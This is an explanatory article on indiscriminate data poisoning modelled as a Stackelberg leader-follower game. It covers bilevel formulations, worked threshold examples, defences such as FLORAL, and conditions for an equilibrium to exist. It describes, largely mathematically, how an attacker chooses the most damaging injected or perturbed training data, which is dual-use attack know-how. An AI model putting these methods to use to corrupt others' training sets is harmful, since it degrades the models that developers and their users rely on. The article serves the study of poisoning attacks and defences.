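# Data poisoning as a leader-follower game: when an equilibrium exists and whether it gives the strongest poison

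## How does poisoning a training set become a leader-follower game?

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves badly or as the attacker wants. Developers of spam filters, image classifiers and language models take many of their training examples from sources they do not control, such as public web pages and messages from strangers. Anyone who can write to such a source has some influence over the model, even without access to it.

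The attacker acts before training starts, and the developer then trains on whatever data has arrived. Game theory models this order of events as a Stackelberg game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934. A leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. In poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the victim, the learner that trains on the poisoned data, is the follower. The victim sees the data set but usually does not know that anyone has tampered with it, so it trains as it always would. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) lists data poisoning among the games in which the learner follows. If the defender commits first, the game is different.

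An attacker who can predict the victim's response can look for the data set that leads to the worst model. The resulting pair of poison and model is the equilibrium of the game. In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) stated that with certain loss functions this equilibrium gives the most powerful poison, meaning the one that gives the victim's model the lowest test accuracy. Whether they are right depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how each side measures success.

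### Training, test accuracy and indiscriminate poisoning

A classifier takes an input x, say the pixels of a photograph, and returns one of K labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training starts from a set S of n examples (x_i, y_i), each an input with its correct label, and searches for the θ that makes the average loss on S small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The developer ultimately wants high test accuracy, which is the share of new, clean examples that the model labels correctly. A low loss on S is a good stand-in for high test accuracy as long as S resembles the new examples, but poisoning changes S so that it no longer does.

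The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during training, and sorts attacks by the damage they do. Availability poisoning, which researchers also call indiscriminate poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger pattern. In one early indiscriminate attack on spam filters, the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block real messages.

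The focus here is indiscriminate poisoning, but the mathematical form of the problem is almost the same for targeted poisoning. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one formula for both. The attacker measures damage on a representative clean sample for an indiscriminate attack and on a chosen subset for a targeted one.

### Adding points and changing points

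An attacker with the power of *injection* leaves the n clean examples unchanged and adds up to q new ones. This budget, q, is usually a small share of the clean data, and 3% is common in experiments. The new points must lie in some feasible set. A pixel value, for example, must stay within its normal range. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved that under mild conditions the attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget. If clean-looking points are feasible, the attacker can use any surplus points to imitate the clean data.

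An attacker with the power of *perturbation* changes the existing inputs, usually all of them, each by a bounded amount, without adding data or changing labels. For images, the bound, written ε, is usually 8/255, so each pixel value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which human viewers do not notice. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave its name to training data altered in this way so that models trained on it do badly on clean data.

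Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider injection the more realistic threat, because an attacker would have to breach the victim's database to change its existing data. No breach is needed when the "attacker" owns the data and controls every example before release. For example, a person who posts photographs may not want a company to train a face recogniser on them. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it.

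An attacker who injects 3% poisoned data leaves about 97% of the training set clean, while one who perturbs the whole set changes every example slightly. We can therefore learn little about which attacker was cleverer by comparing accuracy across the two settings.

### The pieces of the game

The attacker's move is a poison A, chosen from the set Γ of all poisons that the budget allows. Under injection, A is a list of q labelled points from the feasible set. Under perturbation, A assigns to each training example (x, y) a shift A(x, y) in which no coordinate exceeds ε in size. The victim's move is a parameter vector θ from a set Θ, which determines the hypothesis class. This class contains the models the victim can choose from, such as one network architecture with weights in a bounded range.

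The victim wants a low training loss on the data it receives. Let L_c(x, y; θ) be its loss on one example. Under injection its objective is

J_c(A, θ) = [ Σ L_c(x_i, y_i; θ) + Σ L_c(x′_k, y′_k; θ) ] / (n + q),

where the first sum runs over the n clean examples and the second over the q injected ones. Under perturbation it is

J_c(A, θ) = [ Σ L_c(x_i + A(x_i, y_i), y_i; θ) ] / n.

A best response to A is any θ in Θ that minimises J_c(A, θ). Neural-network training seldom reaches an exact minimum, so Liu and colleagues work with near-best responses. These form the set BR_η(A) of all θ whose training loss is less than a fixed tolerance η above the minimum.

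The attacker's payoff is the loss of the trained model on clean data. If D is the distribution of clean examples and L_a the loss by which the attacker measures damage, then

J_a(θ) = the average of L_a(x, y; θ) over (x, y) drawn from D.

The poison affects this expression only through the θ that it induces. In practice nobody can average over all of D, so Lu and colleagues score the attack on a held-out clean sample, and Liu and colleagues score it on the clean training set. Liu and colleagues also negate the expression and let the attacker minimise it, which describes the same game.

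The attacker's problem is then

maximise J_a(θ_A) over A in Γ, where θ_A minimises J_c(A, θ) over θ in Θ.

This problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. Using the first formula for J_c gives the injection version, and using the second gives the perturbation version. A solution (A*, θ*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that θ* is a best response to A* and no other allowed poison would leave the attacker better off once the victim had responded to it. If several models tie as best responses, the definition also needs a rule for choosing among them. A cautious attacker judges A by the highest clean accuracy among the near-best responses, called the guaranteed accuracy V(A).

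This formulation assumes that the attacker can work out θ_A in advance. Suya and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the clean data or its distribution, the hypothesis class, the loss and the learning algorithm. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, relax this assumption for a newer use of the game. Their leader is a company that publishes a large model's step-by-step reasoning and wants to stop rivals from training a smaller model on that text. The company does not know how the rivals will train, so Hartman and colleagues replace the victim's single minimisation with a set of possible training algorithms and evaluate the poison against the one that learns the most from the data.

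### Three ways to score a prediction

The choice of L_c and L_a matters a lot, and three options are common. Suppose the model gives each class k a score f_k and predicts the class with the highest score.

*Cross-entropy* turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j), and defines the loss as −log p_y, where y is the true class. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, the loss is −[y log m + (1 − y) log(1 − m)], where m is the predicted probability of class 1. The loss grows without bound as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero.

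*Margin loss*, or Carlini-Wagner loss, is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. It is negative when the model classifies the input correctly. *Zero-one accuracy* is 1 if the margin loss is negative and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a mistake. Its average over D is the test accuracy.

A model might give three classes scores of 2, 0.5 and −1. If the first class is the true one, its probability is 0.79, the cross-entropy is 0.24, the margin loss is −1.5, and the prediction is correct. If the second class is the true one, the cross-entropy is 1.74, the margin loss is 1.5, and the model has made one mistake. If the first score then rises from 2 to 10 in this second case, the cross-entropy and margin loss both rise to about 9.5, but the model has still made only one mistake. The change greatly increases the objective of an attacker who maximises cross-entropy but doesn't affect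 that of an attacker who counts errors.

### A worked example

Let the inputs be points on a line. Positive examples are uniform on [0, 2], negative examples are uniform on [−2, 0], and the two classes are equally common, so a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly. The victim has ten clean points from each class, with a mean of 1 for the positives and −1 for the negatives. It fits a number a to the positives and a number b to the negatives by least squares, then puts its threshold at the midpoint of a and b. The attacker may add two points labelled positive, both at the same position p between −5 and 5.

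Here Γ is the interval [−5, 5] and a move by the victim is a pair (a, b). Leaving out the constant factor 1/22, the training loss is

J_c(p; a, b) = Σ (x_i − a)² + 2(p − a)² + Σ (z_j − b)²,

where the x_i are the clean positives and the z_j the negatives. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 12a = 10 + 2p, so a = (5 + p)/6. The attacker has not touched the negatives, so b = −1. Each p therefore has exactly one best response, with its threshold at

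t = (a + b)/2 = (p − 1)/12.

If t is above 0, the positives between 0 and t are misclassified. They make up t/2 of the positive class and so t/4 of all examples. The same happens to negatives when t is below 0. Clean accuracy is therefore 1 − |t|/4, and the attacker wants p as far from 1 as the interval permits.

| Position p of the two poisoned points | Threshold t | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
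| −5 | −0.50 | 87.5% |
| −1 | −0.17 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 91.7% |

The equilibrium is p = −5 with the response a = 0, b = −1. Points at −5 lie 6 units from the clean positive mean, while points at 5, though just as far from zero, lie only 4 units from it. A single point at −5 would have left the victim with 93.2%, so the attacker gains by using the full budget.

Suya and colleagues proved a similar result for a more natural learner. Their data points lie on a line, and the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. The victim minimises hinge loss, a convex penalty on points that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, and the attacker may place points anywhere in [−u, u]. Under mild conditions on u and the class means, at least one optimal attack places points only at the ends of the interval, labelled positive at −u and negative at u.

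They also found that a strong enough attacker can reverse the classifier, making its error rate one minus the clean error rate. Something similar would happen in the class-mean example if the attacker could go beyond −11. The positive mean would fall below the negative mean, and a victim that assigned each input to the nearer mean would mislabel most inputs. At p = −12, its accuracy would be 27%.

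Larger models can also have a single best response. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study a victim that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability and trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty λ‖β‖² on its weights β. The attacker fixes the labels of its q points in advance, then chooses their features between 0 and 1 to raise the cross-entropy on the clean training data. For any λ above zero, the penalty makes the training loss strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, which is not guaranteed for neural networks. The condition that the gradient is zero can then replace the victim's optimisation, as 12a = 10 + 2p did above, turning the bilevel problem into a single-level one with an extra constraint.

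### Why the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the attacker maximises exactly what the victim minimises. Poisoning is generally not zero-sum, even when both sides use the same loss function, because the victim minimises average loss on poisoned data while the attacker maximises average loss on clean data.

The class-mean example shows how much the two can differ when the attacker can perturb each of the twenty training points by at most 0.5. The attacker's best move is to shift all of them in the same direction. If it shifts them to the left, the means become 0.5 and −1.5, the threshold moves to −0.5, and clean accuracy drops to 87.5%. The victim's training loss does not change, because every point is as far from its class mean as before.

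A zero-sum attacker in the same position would instead try to raise the training loss, and so lower the victim's payoff, as much as possible. Suppose each class has five points on each side of its mean. The loss is then highest when every point moves 0.5 away from its class mean. This leaves both means unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays at 100%.

On real images, a poison can even improve the victim's payoff. Huang and colleagues alternated between training a network and adjusting each training image, within the 8/255 bound, to further reduce the network's loss on it. The idea is that a model learns almost nothing from an image on which it already has almost no error. They tested these changes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. A ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.77% test accuracy after training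 on the clean photographs and 19.93% after training on the altered ones.

Some attacks use a zero-sum form anyway, because a single shared objective is easier to optimise. This works with injection in the class-mean example, where the minimised training loss rises by (5/3)(p − 1)² and so is also highest at p = −5. But Lu and colleagues warn that the shared objective may not reflect the poison's effect on test data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a three-layer neural network had 98.07% accuracy after a zero-sum attack and 98.04% with no poison.

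### Where the formulation came from

Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, modelled the contest between a spammer and a spam filter as a Stackelberg game. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the adversary first perturbs the whole training set and the learner then fits a linear discriminant, a classifier whose boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Liu and Chawla noted that even a linear Stackelberg game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and they used local search on real spam. In *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (2010), they studied a version with convex losses.

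Other researchers arrived at the same mathematics without emphasizing the game. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which are classifiers that seek a wide margin between classes, and later researchers have treated their attack as a bilevel problem. In 2019, Feng and colleagues formulated the bilevel problem for bounded changes to a whole training set, using a second neural network to produce the changes.

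Lu, Kamath and Yu applied the explicit game to neural networks in 2022, with an attacker who injects points. They argued that the Stackelberg description is more suggestive than the equivalent bilevel one because it shows the order of moves. They defined the equilibrium and gave algorithms for approaching it, but did not study whether one exists. In 2024, Liu, Wang and Gao proved that, for unlearnable examples, an equilibrium exists when the losses are continuous and the victim's parameters are restricted to a compact set, such as a box of bounded weights. They also claimed that with a suitable loss the equilibrium poison is the strongest.

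## Does it matter whether the attacker or the defender moves first?

A developer who scrapes training data from the web trains on whatever attackers have already put there, so the attacker leads. In other situations the defender leads. An email provider that releases a spam filter moves first, because spammers can test their messages against the filter before sending them. A developer who publishes a training rule, such as "discard the 3% of examples with the highest loss", also moves first, because an attacker can then design poison to get past it. If neither side can find out what the other has done, game theorists treat the moves as simultaneous, even if one side acted days earlier.

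### Committing to a model or to a training rule

A learner who leads could commit to a finished model, with its parameters θ fixed. Poisoning cannot hurt this learner, because new training data no longer change the model. The attacker can only alter the inputs that the model meets in use. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get past a finished filter is evading it, while one who sends messages meant for the filter's next training set is poisoning it. In an evasion game, the attacker's shifts A do not act through training but appear directly inside the loss that both sides care about:

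average of L(x + A(x, y), y; θ).

To lead in a poisoning game, the learner has to commit to a training rule R, which turns any data set into a model. The attacker picks the poison A that maximises J_a(R(A)), and the learner chooses R knowing this. In the class-mean example, two poisoned positives at −5 cut the victim's accuracy to 87.5%. Suppose the clean positives lie at 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9, with the negatives as their mirror image. If the learner announces that it will use medians instead of means, two points at −5 move the positive median only from 1 to 0.8. The threshold moves to −0.1, and accuracy is 97.5%. No other position for the two points does more damage.

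Every victim trains by some rule, even if that rule is only to minimise the training loss. The attacker faces the same problem whether we call such a victim a follower or say that it committed to that rule before the attack. Moving first helps a learner only if it chooses its rule with attackers in mind.

A defender can also knowingly move second. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), which concerns algorithms that find clusters in networks, the attacker moves first and the defender reinforces the algorithm in response. The attacker anticipates this response when minimising its own loss. The solution method alternates between updating the attack and the defence until both converge.

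### A spam filter that moves first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models a learner who discloses a linear spam filter with weights w. A "data generator", representing all email senders, then changes future messages. It minimises a loss that depends on how the filter scores each message, plus a penalty that grows at a rate ρ with the squared distance between the original and altered features. The learner minimises its own loss on the altered messages, plus a penalty on large weights. It can do this during training by applying the predicted changes to past messages, so the altered copies are a forecast of future mail, not poisoned training data.

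If several replies are equally good for the sender, the learner plans for the one that is worst for the learner, so this is a pessimistic equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer proved that, with a squared-distance penalty, such ties don't occur if the sender's loss is convex and differentiable and the features can take any value. The sender's only best features for each message are then φ(x_i) + τ_i w, where φ(x_i) are the original features and τ_i solves an equation in one unknown. This turns the bilevel problem into a single-level one with one constraint per message. That problem is still not convex in general, but standard solvers can find local solutions.

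Suppose the sender's loss on a spam message is its spam score, and every message has weight 1/n. The equation then gives τ = −1/ρ, and the score of each spam message falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. Doubling the filter's weights doubles the original scores but quadruples the drop. A learner who anticipates this drop therefore has a reason to keep the weights small that a learner who trains only on past mail does not see.

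Brückner and Scheffer criticised models in which the data generator leads, because the adversary then reveals how future data will differ before the learner commits to anything, and the learner only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem. This is a good objection to models of evasion, but a weaker one to models of poisoning, where the victim does receive the attacker's move as part of the training data but cannot tell which part it is.

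### Simultaneous moves

When neither side can observe the other, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied spam filtering this way, with goals that conflict but need not be exact opposites. They identified conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and derived "Nash" versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper summarised such conditions as requirements on both sides' available moves and losses. For example, the two loss functions must be twice differentiable and monotonic in opposite directions.

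A unique equilibrium is still useful to the learner only if the opponent plays it too. Brückner and Scheffer gave three conditions that together justify playing the equilibrium instead of guarding against the worst case:

- The sender is rational and also plays its equilibrium move.
- There is only one equilibrium, since moves taken from two different equilibria can be arbitrarily bad in combination.
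- The sender knows nothing about the chosen filter before generating the data.

A spammer with an account at the email provider can probe the filter and so break the condition on information.

### In a zero-sum game, it is better to follow

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, compared all three orders in a zero-sum evasion game. The learner picks a neural network to minimise the average loss on altered inputs, and the attacker alters a finite set of inputs to maximise the same loss. They proved that

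loss when the learner leads ≥ loss in simultaneous play ≥ loss when the attacker leads,

where both players may randomise in simultaneous play.

To see why, suppose the learner commits first and its best network has a worst-case loss of v. The learner can use the same network in simultaneous play, where no attack, random or not, can push the loss above v, so the simultaneous value is at most v. By the same reasoning, the simultaneous value is at least the loss the attacker can guarantee by committing first.

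Gao and colleagues showed with a small example that all three values can differ. The learner picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and the entry is the learner's loss. The number a lies between 0 and 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −a |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the learner leads, the attacker replies to row 1 with column 1 and to row 2 with column 2, so the loss is 0 either way. If the attacker leads, the learner replies to column 1 with row 2, for a loss of −1, and to column 2 with row 1, for a loss of −a. The attacker prefers the second, so the value when it leads is −a.

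If the attacker and learner move simultaneously, the game has no *pure* Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of non-random choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. From row 1 and column 1, the learner would switch to row 2. The attacker would then switch to column 2, the learner back to row 1, and the attacker back to column 1.

The game does have a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the learner plays row 1 with probability p, its expected loss is −(1 − p) against column 1 and −ap against column 2. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + a), and the attacker then has no reason to prefer either column. By a similar calculation, the attacker plays column 1 with probability a/(1 + a). The expected loss at equilibrium is −a/(1 + a). With a = 0.5, the learner's loss is 0 when it leads, −0.33 on average when both players move simultaneously, and −0.5 when the attacker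 leads.

The learner can also get −a/(1 + a) as the leader if it publishes the probabilities but keeps the chosen row secret. The follower has an advantage in this game because it sees the leader's actual choice, and randomising in secret hides that choice. Rota Bulò and colleagues made the same point about real filters. An attacker who does not know exactly which classifier it faces has to change its messages more to evade it at the same expected rate.

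The same cycling can occur with neural networks. Given two networks with the same architecture, there may be no third with that architecture whose loss against every attack is the average of theirs. Choosing between the two at random gives that average as the expected loss. If both players can use any probability distribution over their moves, the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the payoff is continuous and the sets of moves are compact. Gao and colleagues used this theorem for simultaneous play. Under the same assumptions, both of their leader-follower games have an equilibrium without randomisation.

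Rota Bulò and colleagues restricted each player to a family of distributions described by a few parameters, so they needed further conditions to prove that an equilibrium exists. It does if the parameter sets are compact and convex, the expected costs are continuous, and each player's cost is quasi-convex in its own parameters, which roughly means that it has no separate low regions. Uniqueness requires stronger conditions, including that a matrix of second derivatives, the pseudo-Jacobian, is positive definite. With one parameter per player and equal weights, this holds if each cost curves upwards in the player's own parameter and the product of the two curvatures exceeds the square of the average cross-derivative. Roughly, each player's cost has to depend more on its own choice than on the interaction between the two.

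### Why leading can help when the game is not zero-sum

If the two sides' interests partly overlap, a leader may steer the follower towards an outcome that is better for both. Suppose a developer can screen its data, which adds 1 to its loss. An attack adds 3 to the developer's loss with or without screening, but screening removes the attacker's profit. Each cell gives the developer's loss and then the attacker's gain.

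| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Screening | 4, −1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker moves first, it attacks, because the developer's best reply is not to screen. The same happens if both move at once, and the developer loses 3 in either case. If the developer moves first and commits to screening, the attacker would lose 1 by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and the developer loses only 1. This commitment works only because the developer can't abandon screening after the attacker has decided, although it would prefer to.

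If the follower always has a single best reply, the leader never does worse than in a pure Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its equilibrium move and the follower will make the equilibrium reply.

In poisoning, leading can also help the developer because a real follower lacks full information and minimises the training loss instead of maximising clean accuracy. If the developer cares only about clean accuracy and the attacker only wants to lower it, their ultimate goals are exactly opposed, and a fully informed follower would have the advantage. In the class-mean example, such a follower would delete the two poisoned points and keep 100% accuracy. The learner who committed to medians did worse than that, but better than the follower who minimised the training loss.

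### An experiment that reversed the order

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of play matters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with injected points equal to 3% of the training data. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop, attacker leads | Drop, defender leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 2.56 |
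| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The attack did less damage to every victim when the defender led, and the drop for the convolutional network was less than half as large. Over three runs with the attacker leading, the standard deviations were 0.07 points or less. Lu and colleagues reported no spread for the reversed order, but for the two networks the differences between the orders are large compared with those deviations. They concluded that a model would be more robust if the defender acted one step ahead, even without any defence strategy.

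It is unclear whether the experiment supports this conclusion. Lu and colleagues said only that the defender acts first in the reversed version, and gave no objective or algorithm for it. The README for their code, *TGDA Attack*, does not mention it either. If only the order of moves changed, the attacker would have nothing to optimise, because poison cannot affect a victim whose weights are already fixed. Lu and colleagues noted that simple gradient methods give the attacker a gradient of zero for this reason. The reversed attack must therefore have differed from the original in more than the order of moves.

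The paper's general test procedure also trains a new victim from scratch on the clean data and the finished poison. If this experiment used that procedure, the tested victim moved last in both columns, and the experiment compared two ways of making poison, not two orders of play. The smaller drops would then mean that an attacker does better by anticipating how the victim will retrain. Another of the paper's tests supports this interpretation, since accuracy fell by only 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network when the simulated victim did not retrain during the attack.

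### A defence in which the model leads

Label poisoning changes the training labels but not the inputs. For example, a dishonest annotator could mark favourable film reviews as unfavourable. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposed a defence called FLORAL, formulated as a non-zero-sum Stackelberg game with the model as leader and the attacker as follower.

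The model is a support vector machine. Training gives each example i a weight λ_i between 0 and a cap C, and examples with large weights have the most influence on the boundary between the classes. In each round of training, a simulated attacker sees the current weights, finds the B examples with the largest weights, and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random. The training algorithm then takes one gradient step on the relabelled data and adjusts the weights to satisfy the model's constraints. In the experiments, B was twice k.

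Bal and colleagues rejected a zero-sum version of the game, in which the attacker would maximise the model's training loss. That attacker would flip the labels of the points farthest from the decision boundary. These flips are easy to spot, and support vector machines are fairly robust to them, so flipping the labels of the most influential points does more harm.

Bal and colleagues proved that the training process is locally stable. If it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, it stays close and converges to that equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker's choice of labels at the equilibrium is unique, with no ties over which k examples have the largest weights. Small changes in the weights then leave the top k the same, so the attacker keeps flipping the same labels, and the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor in each round. They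 also proved convergence from any starting point under a stronger condition, a large enough gap between the kth and (k+1)th largest weights.

The proof covers only an attacker who always flips the top k labels, whereas the algorithm flips k labels chosen at random from a larger group. Bal and colleagues also assume that an equilibrium exists. They define it as a pair of weights and flipped labels in which each is optimal given the other. This is closer to a Nash equilibrium than to a Stackelberg one, because a Stackelberg leader would also consider how its weights affect which labels the attacker flips.

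The shrinking factor is also not always below 1 when the steps are small, as Bal and colleagues assume. They measure distance by the largest difference in any one weight. With the kernel in their experiments, which rates the similarity of two examples between 0 and 1, the factor is below 1 only if each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1, which is false for densely packed data. If no two examples are identical, the model's optimization problem with fixed labels is strictly convex, so the local result can be repaired by using Euclidean distance instead. The global result relies on the same factor and is harder to repair.

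Bal and colleagues trained models on poisoned labels, tested them on clean ones, and averaged the results over five runs. On Moon, a synthetic data set with two features, FLORAL had a final accuracy of 76.8% when 25% of the training labels were poisoned. An ordinary support vector machine reached 71.7% and a small neural network 64.7%. When the training labels were clean, FLORAL and the ordinary support vector machine were almost equal, at 96.6% and 96.8%.

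On IMDB film reviews with 40% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy, against 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. But FLORAL used features extracted from RoBERTa, and an ordinary support vector machine reached 85.8% with the same features. Most of the nine-point improvement therefore came from changing the type of classifier, and about 0.6 points came from the game.

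In these tests, the attacker did not respond to FLORAL, because Bal and colleagues chose the poisoned labels in advance, using a linear classifier for Moon and a fine-tuned RoBERTa for the reviews. They also reported better accuracy than the baselines against three label attacks from earlier research, but cautioned that the defence may work less well against others. An attacker who designed the labels to defeat FLORAL would be a harder test of a defence that commits first.

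## When does an equilibrium exist?

An attacker may have no strongest poison, just as there is no smallest positive number. For every allowed poison there might be a slightly stronger one, while a sequence of these stronger poisons converges to one that is much weaker. The attacker's problem would then have no solution, and the game would have no equilibrium. Whether this can happen depends largely on what the attacker assumes about ties between models that fit the poisoned data equally well.

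### Two ways to break a tie

Two neural networks can have the same training loss on poisoned images and still label clean images very differently. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) describes the two usual assumptions about which one the follower picks. Under the optimistic convention, the follower picks whichever of its best responses is best for the leader, and under the pessimistic convention, it picks the one that is worst for the leader.

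Let BR(A) be the set of exact best responses to a poison A. An optimistic attacker solves

minimise, over A in Γ, the *lowest* clean accuracy among θ in BR(A),

and a pessimistic attacker solves

minimise, over A in Γ, the *highest* clean accuracy among θ in BR(A).

The random starting weights and the order of the training examples determine which of the tied models a real victim ends up with, not any intent to help or hurt the attacker. The pessimistic value is the one an attacker can rely on, because it holds whichever model results.

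Liu and colleagues use the pessimistic convention in their existence theorem, but their algorithm searches over the poison and the model together, which is the optimistic form of the problem. A practical reason to prefer the optimistic form is that it can often be rewritten as a single optimisation if the follower's problem is convex and regular enough (Pujara and Sinha, 2025, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*). A pessimistic problem has in effect three levels, because the leader must also find the worst of the follower's best responses.

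### The optimistic case

The standard existence theorem for the optimistic case requires the sets Γ and Θ to be compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded, and the payoffs to be continuous. Accuracy is not continuous, since it jumps whenever a prediction changes. For the rest of this section, the attacker's payoff is therefore a continuous clean score s(θ), such as the negative of the average clean loss. The next section returns to accuracy.

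Let m(A) be the lowest training loss the victim can reach on A. Under these conditions, m is continuous. Suppose a sequence of poisons A_k converges to A, and their best responses θ_k converge to θ. Then J_c(A_k, θ_k) = m(A_k) for every k. Both sides are continuous, so J_c(A, θ) = m(A), and θ is a best response to A.

The graph of the response set is therefore closed. It consists of every pair (A, θ) where θ is a best response to A. Because it lies inside a compact set, it is also compact, and a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a minimum. A pair with the lowest clean score is an optimistic equilibrium.

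*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) proves a version of this theorem for one leader and several followers. The followers must have a response to at least one of the leader's moves, but not to all of them.

Salas's version also covers games where the leader's move limits the follower's options. Those options must then vary continuously with the leader's move, which Salas considers the theorem's most demanding condition. Poisoning meets this condition automatically because the attacker changes the data, not the set of weights the victim can choose from.

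### A game with no pessimistic equilibrium

Suppose the attacker picks a number a from 0 to 1. The victim picks a number θ from 0 to 1, which stands for the victim's clean accuracy, and the victim's training loss is a(θ − a)².

If a is above 0, the only best response is θ = a. The attacker can therefore push accuracy down to 0.1, 0.01 or lower by choosing a smaller a. At a = 0, however, the training loss is zero for every θ from 0 to 1, so all of these values are best responses.

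The guaranteed accuracy therefore equals a when a > 0 and 1 when a = 0. Its infimum, or greatest lower bound, is 0, but no choice of a attains it, so a pessimistic attacker has no best move.

An optimistic equilibrium does exist, at a = 0 and θ = 0. But a = 0 guarantees the attacker nothing, since the victim could equally well respond with an accuracy of 1. The only other move that guarantees the attacker nothing is a = 1.

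The same thing can happen in engineering. *A Pessimistic Bilevel Stochastic Problem for Elastic Shape Optimization* (Burtscheidt, Claus and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who chooses a material and a tester who then chooses the forces applied to it. In its small example, the tester has two equally good choices only when the design parameter u equals 1. The designer's worst-case cost falls towards −1 as u rises towards 1, but jumps to 1 at u = 1.

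### The extra condition for the pessimistic case

A function on a compact set has a minimum if it is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot jump upward at a limit point. The guaranteed accuracy in the example jumps upward, from nearly 0 to 1, when a reaches 0.

To rule out such jumps, the standard pessimistic theorem also requires the response set to be lower semicontinuous. This means that, for any response to A, every poison sufficiently close to A has a response close to that one. Single-loop methods for pessimistic problems rely on the same property, which *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) calls inner semicontinuity.

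In the example, θ = 1 is a best response at a = 0, but for a slightly above 0 the only best response is close to 0. The graph of the response set is still closed, which is why the optimistic equilibrium exists. A closed graph ensures that any limit of best responses is also a best response, but additional best responses can still appear at the limit, as θ = 1 does here. These can make the outcome worse for a pessimistic leader, but never better.

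Deepan and colleagues proved that the extra condition is needed only at the limit of a sequence of moves whose values approach the infimum. They also proved that the response set varies continuously in most games, in the sense that the exceptions form a topologically small set. This is of little help to the attacker in the example, because the search for a stronger poison leads to a = 0, the only exception there.

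*A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems* (Bergounioux and Haddou, 2018) uses "lower semi-continuous" for what is really a closed-graph property, and that property is not enough for the pessimistic theorem.

### Allowing for imperfect training

The pessimistic problem becomes easier to solve if the attacker guards against all near-best responses and not only the exact ones. Let the tolerance η be 0.004. In the example the minimum training loss is always 0, so the near-best responses satisfy a(θ − a)² < η. For a above 0, the guaranteed accuracy is then

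V(a) = a + √(η/a), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

| Attacker's move a | Guaranteed accuracy, exact best responses | Guaranteed accuracy, responses within 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A small a now has a drawback. It puts the minimum of the training loss at a low accuracy, but it also makes the loss so flat that much more accurate models have nearly the same loss. Setting the derivative 1 − √η/(2a^(3/2)) to zero gives a = (η/4)^(1/3), which is 0.1 here. The guaranteed accuracy at that point is 0.1 + √0.04 = 0.3.

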